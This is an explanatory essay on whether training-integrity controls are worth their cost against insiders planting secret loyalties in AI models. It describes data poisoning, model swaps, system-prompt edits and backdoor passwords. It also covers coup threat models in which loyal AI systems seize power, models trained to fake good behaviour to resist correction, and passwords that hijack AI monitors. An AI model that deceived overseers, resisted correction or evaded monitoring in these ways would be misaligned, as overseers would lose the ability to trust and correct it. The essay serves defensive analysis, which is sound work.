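# Are training-integrity controls worth their cost before any insider is shown to have tampered with an AI model's goals?

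## What is insider goal tampering, and which controls are meant to stop it?

Insider goal tampering occurs when someone with legitimate access to an AI model's training pipeline changes the model's goals, or whom it favours, without authorisation or disclosure. The pipeline consists of the data, code, people and machines that turn raw text and feedback into a finished model. The insider can be anyone with access to it, from an intern to the chief executive. Companies can guard against tampering with training-integrity controls, which prevent, record or reveal unauthorised changes to training data, code, weights or instructions. Banks and software firms have used versions of most of these controls for decades, but some fit AI models badly because of how a model comes to behave as it does.

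### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model's behaviour comes from training and is stored in its weights, a file of billions or trillions of numbers. Nobody can simply look up a goal in that file, whereas a programmer can read the code of ordinary software and work out what it will do. An insider who wants the model to have different goals therefore has to change something that feeds into the weights, replace the weights, or add instructions on top of them.

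In pre-training, the first stage, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch of predictions. The AI company Anthropic describes the data for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. An insider could add documents to this mix or weaken the filters meant to remove bad ones. Data poisoning means adding examples chosen to give a model behaviour its developer did not intend. Outsiders can attempt it too, by planting text on public websites, but they can't know whether their text will survive the filters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) likens their method to "spray and pray". An insider who can read the filter code can predict much better which documents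 will get through.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then train it further to give answers that people or other models score highly. An insider could alter the examples or the scoring. Most of this data is private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly than web text, because companies expect poisoned data to come from outside. This is a plausible guess, but few outsiders can see how companies vet their data.

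Companies also write down how the model ought to behave. Anthropic released one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in full for anyone to read and reuse. Engineers can turn a document like this into training material, for example by writing code that generates conversations following its rules. An insider could edit the copy that this code reads and leave the published copy unchanged.

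The training machines save the model's weights at intervals, as checkpoints, and again at the end, as a final file. An insider could take a copy, train it further and replace the real one with it, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. They worry about this more than about cruder edits, such as setting some weights to zero or adding random noise, because those leave obvious traces.

When the model is in service, the company places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. Editing the system prompt doesn't require retraining the model. An edit leaves the trained goals unchanged and has no effect once deleted, but until then it can change whom the model favours. It could also contain a code word that triggers behaviour someone trained in earlier.

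This sequence has no fixed end in practice. Companies keep training frontier models and updating them after release, as the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out, so every update brings new opportunities to tamper at the later stages.

### What counts as goal tampering

Analysts worry most about a form of goal tampering called secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Someone must have deliberately trained the loyalty into the model. The literature calls the favoured actor, or beneficiary, the "principal". Goal tampering is slightly broader, since an insider could also bias a model towards a cause that benefits nobody in particular.

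Stealing a model is different from tampering with its goals. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets in) from integrity (keeping things unaltered), and stealing a model's weights breaches only confidentiality, because the original model still behaves as before. A company can therefore have excellent defences against copying and still not know who edited last month's training data.

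Sabotage also breaches integrity, but it is meant to make the model less capable, less reliable, or more expensive to run. That damage tends to show up on benchmarks that developers already run, whereas a model with altered goals may score as well as before.

Every developer steers its models' values, and many people will dislike a given company's choices. When a choice is public, they can argue with it, regulate it or buy from someone else, which is why Kwon and colleagues leave overt loyalties to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny. An open loyalty can still be dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which is mainly about how AI could help a small group seize power, gives the example of military robots that openly obey a head of state even when the orders are illegal. Such robots could do far more damage than a chatbot with a minor secret bias,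 but their loyalty isn't a result of tampering, and training-integrity controls would do nothing about it.

Disclosure matters in the definition because a chief executive can authorise nearly anything. A change is still secret if the rest of the company, its auditors and its customers don't know about it, even if the chief executive ordered it.

### How often the loyalty is active, and how freely the model acts

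Secret loyalties vary a good deal, and Kwon and colleagues sort them along two dimensions, which the research group Forethought sets out in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth is about when the loyalty operates. At the narrow end it needs a particular trigger, such as a password; at the broad end the model continuously judges whether the situation calls for it. Action-space breadth is about what the model then does, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model thinks would help. The corners look roughly like this:

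| | Action fixed in advance | Model picks its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a trigger** | At a code word, puts one particular flaw into the software it is writing | At a code word, starts looking for ways to help the beneficiary |
| **Always active** | Judges when the beneficiary's interests are at stake, then gives the same slanted answer | Weighs every task for chances to help and for the risk of discovery |

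The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The attacker decides when the model acts and what it does. In the bottom right corner, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model has to identify who the beneficiary is, what that person wants and when it would be prudent to hold back. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models towards the narrow end. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to push users, under narrow conditions, towards extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician, and to act as normal assistants otherwise.

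How much a control can find depends on where the attack falls in the table. In experiments by Anthropic researchers, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that planting a goal that holds up across many situations probably takes much more poisoned data, which gives reviewers more chances to notice. The essay treats the size of the difference as an open question, so it can't yet be relied on heavily.

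### How the controls work

The simplest control is to limit who has access. *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the American research institute RAND, recommends that only authorised roles be able to start or modify a training run, and that people get access to sensitive data only as their work requires. This reduces the number of people who could tamper with a model and the number of suspects if someone does. But the people who train the model still need access. The control also doesn't constrain senior staff very well, since they often have the authority to override security rules or can pass off unusual access as a business need.

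Separation of duties divides the work so that no one person controls every stage. Davidson and colleagues sketch a version for post-training in which one team writes the specification, a second writes general code for turning any specification into training data, a third produces the data from this particular specification, and a fourth trains the model. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a loyalty, but a person who controls only the data may still manage a simple backdoor, and all four teams usually answer to the same boss. Banerjee and Aarne, who want separate teams to build separate parts of the data filters, concede that dividing up knowledge this way gives more power to the few researchers who still understand the whole.

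With two-person approval, software blocks a change until a second authorised person accepts it. Banerjee and Aarne would apply the rule to edits of datasets, updates to data filters and the release of a model into service. Davidson and colleagues want several people to review all the code used in development. They argue that a sophisticated loyalty may need very specific code that a reviewer would notice, but they also note that two people can conspire.

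The second approver may also not understand the change, in which case their approval adds very little protection. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges, and that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside frontier companies. The second figure counts records of agents' work, so it is weak evidence of how carefully people approve changes to training. But the study also cites an industry admission that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

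Even a careful reader can miss poisoned data, because some of it shows no visible sign of tampering. The clearest demonstration is Phantom Transfer, a 2026 attack described in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. Researchers prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions, and filtered every overt reference to the country out of the answers. A different model fine-tuned on the filtered answers still became pro-British. An AI judge given an exact description of the attack failed to stop it. It is unknown whether the same method could instill a full secret loyalty, which would involve scheming on the country's behalf and not just liking it. But the result shows a serious limit on what approving data by reading it can achieve.

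Other controls keep records. A tamper-evident log records who changed what and when, and nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. It usually relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that comes out completely different if even one character changes. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so rewriting an old entry breaks the chain from that point onward. Someone outside the administrators' reach has to hold a copy of the latest hash, or an administrator could rebuild the entire chain unnoticed. A log does not prevent tampering by itself, but it helps if somebody reads it or if a would-be tamperer expects that somebody will.

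Write-once storage is a cruder and sturdier control. The hardware or software accepts new files but prevents old ones from being overwritten or deleted. RAND recommends it for backups and especially for logs. For training data, this means an edited dataset can be stored beside the original but can't replace it. If the data was already poisoned when it was first stored, write-once storage preserves the poisoned version.

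Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what was done to it. The record includes an address and a date for web text, and the name of the model that wrote it for synthetic text. The model's name matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from text written by a closely related model, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. Provenance lets investigators trace bad data to its source and find everything else from that source. It can't show that a source was honest, and an insider who fills in the record can falsify it.

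Companies also filter training data for poison, but an attacker may need to plant only a tiny share of the data to get past even a very good filter. In the experiments with 250 documents, the poison came to about 287,000 tokens (fragments of words). Banerjee and Aarne assume that the same amount would work on a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and that a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would then have to plant 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the total. The first assumption extrapolates a long way, since the largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters and the hypothetical one has 5 trillion. But a filter that misses only one poisoned item in a thousand would be extraordinarily good, and the calculation ignores the harmless text it would discard by mistake. Attackers can also target the filter, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest occasionally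 planting known bad samples to check whether it still catches them.

A weight fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the finished weights. The company computes it as soon as training ends, stores it in several safe places and recomputes it later. If the two codes match, the weights have not changed. This check is about as close to certain as anything in the field, but it cannot detect tampering that happened before the first fingerprint. If someone poisoned the training data in March and the company took the fingerprint in June, the poisoned model will still match.

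Fingerprinting a model's weights with a hash mostly fails during training. A hash is useful only when there is a known correct value to compare it with, and each training step, honest or dishonest, changes the weights to values nobody knew beforehand. In principle, a checker could rerun a stretch of training from the same starting point and see whether the same weights come out, but large training runs don't repeat exactly. Thousands of chips add up numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and even a difference too small to matter in practice gives an entirely different hash. Making training exactly repeatable is a research problem, and Banerjee and Aarne list it as one of the more promising directions.

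Checkpoints fill part of the gap. A saved copy no longer changes, so the company can fingerprint and sign it like a finished model and detect any later swap. Investigators can also look back through checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared, and the company can restart training from before then. Developers routinely record the model's prediction error at each checkpoint. Clumsy tampering with the weights shows up as a sudden jump in that error, but well-made poisoned data need not cause one. What happened between two checkpoints also stays unverified. Verifying it completely would mean storing the weights, the data batch, the random seeds and more at every step, which Banerjee and Aarne expect would overwhelm the available storage.

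The next control is meant to catch model swaps by checking that the model in service is the one the company approved. Someone independent of the training team periodically compares the hash of the running model's weights with that of the approved checkpoint, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. The system prompt isn't part of the weights, so it needs its own approval and hash. Otherwise, an insider could edit the prompt and the weight check would miss it.

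An alignment audit checks whether a model has hidden objectives, which none of the other controls can do. Auditors question the model, test it in staged situations and, where they have access, examine its internal workings. Davidson and colleagues want them to see the training data, the code and the full history of changes to that code as well. In one exercise they cite, the teams with access to the training data found a planted objective, but a team that could only converse with the model did not. Lamerton and Roger likewise found that conversational audits failed to catch their small disloyal models. How well an audit works therefore depends on how much access the auditors have, and audits work better at a company that has kept its records.

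### One small change to a dataset

In a hypothetical case, a company has a fine-tuning dataset of 40,000 example conversations. An engineer on the data team rewrites 300 of them to make the answers slightly more favorable to a certain investor and slightly more critical of the investor's rivals.

At a company without controls, the dataset sits in a shared folder that thirty people can write to. The engineer saves the new file over the old one, and that night's training job uses it. The prediction error looks normal, since 300 fluent answers make up less than 1% of the examples. Testers run their usual benchmarks, none of which mentions the investor, and the company releases the model. Six months later, a journalist notices the slant. With the old file gone, the company cannot tell whether the slant came from web text, an accident of training or a person, and any of the thirty people with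 access could have changed the file.

At a company with the controls, the engineer can't overwrite the file. The edited version is saved beside the original with its own hash, and the training job accepts only datasets whose hashes are on an approved list, which a different team keeps. So the engineer has to ask for approval. A colleague compares the two versions and sees 300 altered conversations, a suspicious number of them about the same man, which may be enough to stop the tampering.

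The colleague may be busy and accept the explanation that these are quality fixes. Even so, the log now contains both names, and the provenance record marks the 300 conversations as edited by hand. Auditors preparing the release get a list of everything that changed since the last one, which gives them a much better starting point than the finished model alone. If the slant surfaces only after release, the company can find the edited conversations, go back to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and train again without them. The engineer knows this in advance and may decide not to try.

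The engineer could avoid the dataset by fine-tuning a private copy of the weights and secretly deploying it, but the running model's fingerprint wouldn't match the approved one. It would work better to recruit the colleague or, if the engineer has the skill, to hide the bias in text that looks innocent. If the chief executive wants the change and can give orders to the data team, the approver and the keepers of the approved list, the controls may not prevent it. They would still force the chief executive to involve several people, and to leave a record unless the chief executive can also have the logging switched off.

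## Why do analysts fear secret loyalties, and when could they become dangerous?

Analysts fear that secret loyalties could do far more harm than a chatbot that quietly favoured one investor, which would mislead some users and embarrass the company behind it. They expect AI models to take over work that now depends on many people's cooperation, including fighting, governing and building the next AI model. Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators rely on others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and engineers can talk to journalists. If AI systems did all these jobs, a person who controlled the systems' loyalties wouldn't have to persuade anyone to cooperate.

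### How a loyalty could spread from a company to an army

Some of the routes to power in the 2025 coup analysis need no secrecy. A head of state can demand obedient military robots openly, but the head of an AI company can't, so secret loyalties are mainly a company leader's tool. The argument runs like this:

1. A company replaces most of its human researchers with AI systems. This assumes that AI becomes good enough to do the research, and that competition pushes companies to let it.
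2. The AI systems do what the company's leader tells them. Davidson and colleagues imagine managers who train their AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, on the grounds that stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. The assumption is that nobody has given the systems a firm rule against planting loyalties, or that the leader can get around it.
3. The leader orders the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. For this to succeed, the leader must be willing, the training must work, and the remaining staff, the auditors and any other AI models must all miss it.
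4. The loyal generation builds its successor and passes the loyalty on. This should be easier than planting the first loyalty, because the builders are now accomplices. It still assumes that the loyalty survives each handover without fading or changing.
5. Armed forces and government departments adopt the company's models, or use them to design systems of their own. This assumes that militaries will entrust real force to autonomous machines and that their vetting will fail.
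6. The systems seize power when the leader gives the word. This assumes that control of part of the military is enough.

Past coups make the final assumption more plausible than it looks. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Plotters succeed largely by convincing the rest of the military that the coup has already worked, so that nobody wants to be the one who resists. Tom Davidson, who led the coup analysis, suggested in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risks, that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

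A defence ministry would test the AI it bought, but outsiders may lack the expertise to examine a project's models if that project gets far ahead. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would deliver as much progress as recently took three years. A four-month lead would then be about as large as the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and ChatGPT. The 40% figure is one person's forecast of something without precedent, so it deserves only modest weight.

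The least plausible steps in the scenario are planting the first loyalty unnoticed and carrying it into military hardware. Davidson and colleagues conceded in 2025 that planting a loyalty in a prominent model without coworkers noticing would be hard, because the training would take a lot of technical work. To show that the idea wasn't pure speculation, they cited the "sleeper agents" of 2024, models that researchers had trained to hide a goal until they could act on it. But they described the deception such training had produced so far as basic and easy to discover.

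Anyone who planted a secret loyalty would also have to worry about being discovered long afterwards. Davidson told Filan that someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the weights. He also thinks company heads will quite likely use AI to gain a bit more influence here and there, but may be unwilling to go as far as planting a secret loyalty.

Filan raised another deterrent, which is that a model able to hide its loyalty to the chief executive could also hide a goal of its own. Even if the chief executive were 95% sure that the model was loyal, a coup would carry a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to a model with other goals, a terrible gamble for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company about to release a model has already accepted some risk of this kind, but granted that a plotter would need to release the model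 faster than a cautious company would. The deterrent probably works best on cautious leaders, who are also the least likely to attempt a coup.

Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than thousands of copies of one chatbot, to control hundreds of kinds of military equipment. Contractors would review the designs, and security staff would already be looking for foreign spies. A secretly loyal model would have to help build all these systems so that one person could ultimately control them, and Davidson thinks this may be impossible.

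### What a catastrophe would require

A coup is only one way secret loyalties could cause harm. In 2026 Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, set out more general conditions for catastrophic harm, all of which must hold at the same time. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, and the model must be able to hide it and be both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it.

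Training doesn't always teach a model what the trainer intended. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure computer code, and the models began to argue that AIs should enslave humans. Banerjee imagines a North Korean agent who wants Claude to slightly favour Pyongyang's view of sanctions and nuclear policy. The agent might instead get a model that praises dictators in general, which people would notice fairly quickly. However, the pro-British models in Phantom Transfer and the small disloyal models that Lamerton and Roger built behaved as intended, without such spillover. Banerjee therefore thinks that attackers can already train the loyalty they want, or soon will be able to. This seems right for narrow loyalties, but neither experiment planted a goal that a model had to pursue flexibly for years, as the coup scenario requires.

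The loyalty also has to survive later training. If an attacker inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of ordinary training could remove it. Inserting it at the end would help, but companies keep updating their models after release. So Banerjee expects a serious attacker to also train the model to resist correction, for example by faking good behaviour when it detects signs that someone is trying to remove the loyalty. Having to do this in secret as well makes the attack more difficult.

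Banerjee is least sure about whether a model could conceal a secret loyalty. A human spy can think in private, keep notes and meet a handler in secret. A company can deny a model nearly all of this by reading the reasoning the model writes out before it answers and by logging every message between models. Banerjee compares the model to a spy permanently wired to a brain scanner, with a team watching the readout. The company's advantage may not last, since more capable models will be harder to monitor.

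Banerjee thinks any one of three skills might make a secretly loyal model capable enough to be dangerous: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, or controlling robots and other physical systems. A very persuasive model could talk its overseers out of their suspicions, though Banerjee finds this rather speculative. Control of robots will probably take longer. Automated AI research should come soonest, and it lets a model pass its loyalty to successors without further help from the attacker. A loyal model's best strategy may then be to behave perfectly for years and tamper only with the training of the next model. The harm could therefore appear long after the original tampering, in a model the attacker never touched.

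In a 2026 research note, Davidson draws a similar line, arguing that poisoned training data becomes potentially catastrophic once AI is about as good as human experts at AI research. Some of the attacks in the note are simpler than a loyalty that is always active. For example, an insider could plant a password that switches the loyalty on, then slip the password into the company's code or a system prompt. Each running copy that read it would pass it to other copies, until most of the company's AI workforce was serving the beneficiary.

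The password could instead only switch off the model's safeguards, which closely resembles an ordinary backdoor. The insider would then have a capable assistant that would help plant a loyalty in a later model, and could use the same password to hijack the AI monitors that might otherwise report this. Davidson worries less about this version, but thinks it is the easiest to carry out and perhaps much harder to defend against.

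### How close AI is to expert-level research

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) come close to testing Davidson's threshold directly. They gave eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI coding agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time each model or expert needed to reach a given score.

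Claude Opus 5.5 came out 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score because results varied enormously from problem to problem.

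On this measure, AI passed expert level during 2026. But the problems were small and came with a quick, reliable way of scoring each attempt, which researchers at the frontier seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had seen how their work would be scored. Still, one would expect such a drop if part of the models' advantage came from having a clear target.

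The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest human contestants began by measuring how much their scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The models' final results have improved more steadily than their efficiency, doubling about every 15 months with no recent acceleration.

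None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Some people will find the models' result reassuring, but these problems apparently reward skilful combination of known methods, so they can't show much about whether models or experts are more inventive.

TasteVal's contestants also don't choose their own problem, though choosing one is much of a researcher's skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It measured how often models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would reach 77%. Agreeing with experts isn't the same as being right, and companies have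 released stronger models since August, but AI looks clearly below expert level in this respect.

The laboratories' own statements fit this mixed picture. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026), which is below the "Critical" rating it gives the same model for cybersecurity. Anthropic's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Claude writes most of it. The Decoder pointed out that more code isn't necessarily more progress, so it is unclear how much this speeds up the research.

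Anthropic has gone further in one demonstration. Nine Claude agents took a safety research problem, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, as The Next Web described in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the company said in June that no AI system could yet design its successor entirely by itself. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

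Jaffe and Sherburn also fed their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that progress on small, tidy problems carries over to the messy work inside AI companies.

AI now seems to match experts at working through well-defined problems but not at deciding which problems are worth working on. Davidson's threshold is vague enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether AI has reached it. The full coup scenario requires more than expert-level ability, because AI would do nearly all the work with hardly any people watching. If Clark is right, that could be only a few years away.

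The Next Web reports that an automated Claude reviewer already checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can take effect. If that reviewer had a hidden loyalty, it could approve changes that would spread the loyalty, and any human reviewers would have to catch them without its help.

### Reasons to worry less

Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely this is. When Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". Davidson reached it by supposing that a couple of the steps had perhaps a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because there is more than one route. The 10% also includes coups by a president, who would usually not need secret loyalties, so the figure for secret loyalties alone should be lower, perhaps much lower. There is also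 little precedent to base an estimate on, because companies have rarely staged coups and Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that seized power with its own weapons.

The attack is also very hard for one person to carry out. Banerjee doubts that a lone researcher could train a sophisticated loyalty into a frontier model without a lot of help from AI, which would rule out most insiders for now. This protection weakens as AI gets better at research. The AI helpers might refuse or report the request, but not if the insider has access to a version without safeguards.

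Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, but considers them easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model ends up with harmful goals that nobody chose. Banerjee gives five reasons, all based on the fact that a secret loyalty has a person behind it.

An attacker who uses AI researchers to do the work has to give them instructions, probably in plain language. A company can monitor those instructions even if it can't follow everything the AI does afterwards. Such monitoring would work well against an ordinary employee but less well against a chief executive, who might demand unmonitored access.

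The loyalty also needs a beneficiary, and the list of plausible ones is short. Banerjee counts about 25 people who deserve close attention, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. Testers could check a model for loyalty to each person in turn. Loyalty to a cause, or to a beneficiary who acted through someone obscure, would be harder to find.

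If investigators trace a loyalty to the person who planted it, the company can remove that person and retrain the model with much more confidence than it could after accidental misalignment, which may recur in the next training run. Foreign governments are an exception, because they can send another agent or hack their way back in.

Defenders may also be able to rehearse the attack by planting loyalties in their own test models, studying the traces, and looking for similar ones in other models. Banerjee stresses that this is only a possibility, and a clever attacker would presumably rehearse too.

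The most useful of the five reasons is probably that different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same beneficiary, because one attacker would struggle to get inside every company. A government could buy models from several companies and have them check each other's work. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control a military robot while another's can shut it down. This could block a coup even if nobody found the loyalty. But it requires the companies' models to be similarly capable, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

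Even if secret loyalties are easier to stop than accidental misalignment, they may still be hard to stop, since nobody can yet reliably rule out accidental misalignment in a very capable model.

Some readers of the coup analysis raised a more basic objection, that AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, matters more. Davidson had argued that coups deserve attention even if they are only a tenth as bad, because so few people work on preventing them. One reader replied that preventing coups could make things worse. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value but rule out an AI takeover, which would destroy nearly all of it, then a human coup would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

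The calculation is valid, but it assumes that a coup would prevent an AI takeover, which is doubtful. Another participant pointed out that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power with few people checking them, because most people would oppose the plan. Misaligned systems would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power, and they might leave the plotter in place as a figurehead for a while.

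Another reader worried that powerful people could exploit the fear of coups. A leader who took the threat seriously might appoint political allies to supervise the AI companies, so that any coup would favour the leader's own side. This would be a fair criticism of controls that put one faction in charge of model training.

Davidson agrees that AI takeover is the more important risk and ranks coups second, but argues that extra effort currently does more good when spent on preventing coups. The ranking makes little practical difference for measures that protect the training process, because a misaligned AI trying to shape its successors would have to tamper with much the same data and code as a human insider.

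## Has anyone tampered with an AI model from the inside?

Yes, but nobody has publicly shown that an insider covertly used training to change a model's goals. Insiders have sabotaged training runs and deleted models, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, says that employees twice changed Grok's instructions without permission. The table orders the known cases by how close they come to goal tampering, not by how much harm they did.

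| What happened | Closest public cases | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Someone damaged a training run or its files | ByteDance, 2024; a Beijing engineer, 2024 | Certain, though the scale of the ByteDance damage is in dispute |
| Someone changed a model's instructions, with visible results | Grok, February and May 2025 | Certain, though only xAI has said who did it |
| A model favoured a person, and its developer had not disclosed this | Grok 4, July 2025 | The behaviour is certain, the intent is not |
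| Someone covertly changed a model's trained goals | None | No publicly known case |

### Sabotage at ByteDance and a deletion in Beijing

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern, Tian Keyu, of altering code to sabotage a research project's training runs in June and July 2024. It said Tian acted out of resentment over how the team shared its resources. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and, as TechNode reported, later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Online rumours put the losses at over $10 million and the number of chips involved at 8,000. ByteDance called both figures seriously exaggerated and said the sabotage hadn't affected its commercial products.

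Tian at first denied any wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. Tian changed that account on a podcast in October 2026, after investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company. Tian said that a newer intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and that managers had done nothing about it. So Tian had GPT write a program to stop or stall that intern's jobs and used it about five times over roughly ten days.

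Former colleagues replied with a long document, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). They said the sabotage lasted four months, beginning with LlamaGen, an intern-led project that used no more than 100 chips, and then moving to Goku, a video generator that mattered much more to the company.

Goku's training went wrong repeatedly but inconsistently from May to July. When only a few of many machines have problems, the fault could lie in the hardware, the data, the settings or the code, and each possibility takes time to rule out. The team reread logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the problem on other machines. Even when a run recovered after a fix, nobody could be sure that the fix had worked.

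On 30 July, a team member happened to notice that someone had edited one machine's data loader, the standard code that feeds examples to a model during training. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. A day later the team found more suspicious code in Tian's own directory, some of which dealt with gradients, the calculations that determine how each training step changes the weights. The colleagues say Tian had been attending the meetings held to find the fault.

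Three of the colleagues signed the document, and 凤凰网 found that two were joint first authors on Goku. They were present, but they were also the people harmed, and neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded when the article appeared. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the colleagues may be blaming Tian for some failures that nobody caused. Still, the difference between ten days and four months is too large to be explained by faulty memory, and code that interferes with gradients fits poorly with an account of stopping someone's program by hand.

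A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what the company sought. It rejected ByteDance's larger claim for damages and demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited all wages from the internship, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian accepts the award, but ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

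In every account, the interference made training fail or stall. Nobody claims that it gave a model a new goal. But an insider who could edit the data loader unnoticed could probably also have used it to feed a model poisoned examples, so the case shows that someone fairly junior can get the access that goal tampering would need.

The colleagues also accuse Tian of something resembling a model swap. Tian led a project with more than a thousand chips to build an image generator using a method called VAR, and put a version on an internal chat server for teammates to try. The colleagues later concluded that this model was really PixArt, which anyone can download. They say the software also added the word "City" to every request, so that a teammate who gave PixArt the same request would not get a matching picture. Nobody has publicly tested this claim. If it is true, the purpose was presumably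 to exaggerate the project's progress, not to plant a loyalty, but a team of specialists still used the wrong model without realising it. Comparing the running model's fingerprint with those of the project's own checkpoints would have exposed the substitution.

The other confirmed case involved much less skill. In September 2024, an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang deleted another department's models and training data at a Beijing company, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). The company had moved Wang's department to new servers and told its staff they could no longer use the old ones, but had left the old logins working. Wang logged in, failed to find the department's folder, opened one belonging to the AI games department and typed a command to delete everything in it.

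The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data and halted the games department's development work. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected the appeal in June 2026. Wang's case isn't evidence of hidden goals, but it shows that people can still have access after being told they have lost it.

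### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, X users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to view, and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin told users an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction after people pointed it out.

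Someone changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary or the many names of the streaming service HBO. Users noticed the same day, and journalists reproduced the behaviour. xAI said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't say what had happened to the person responsible.

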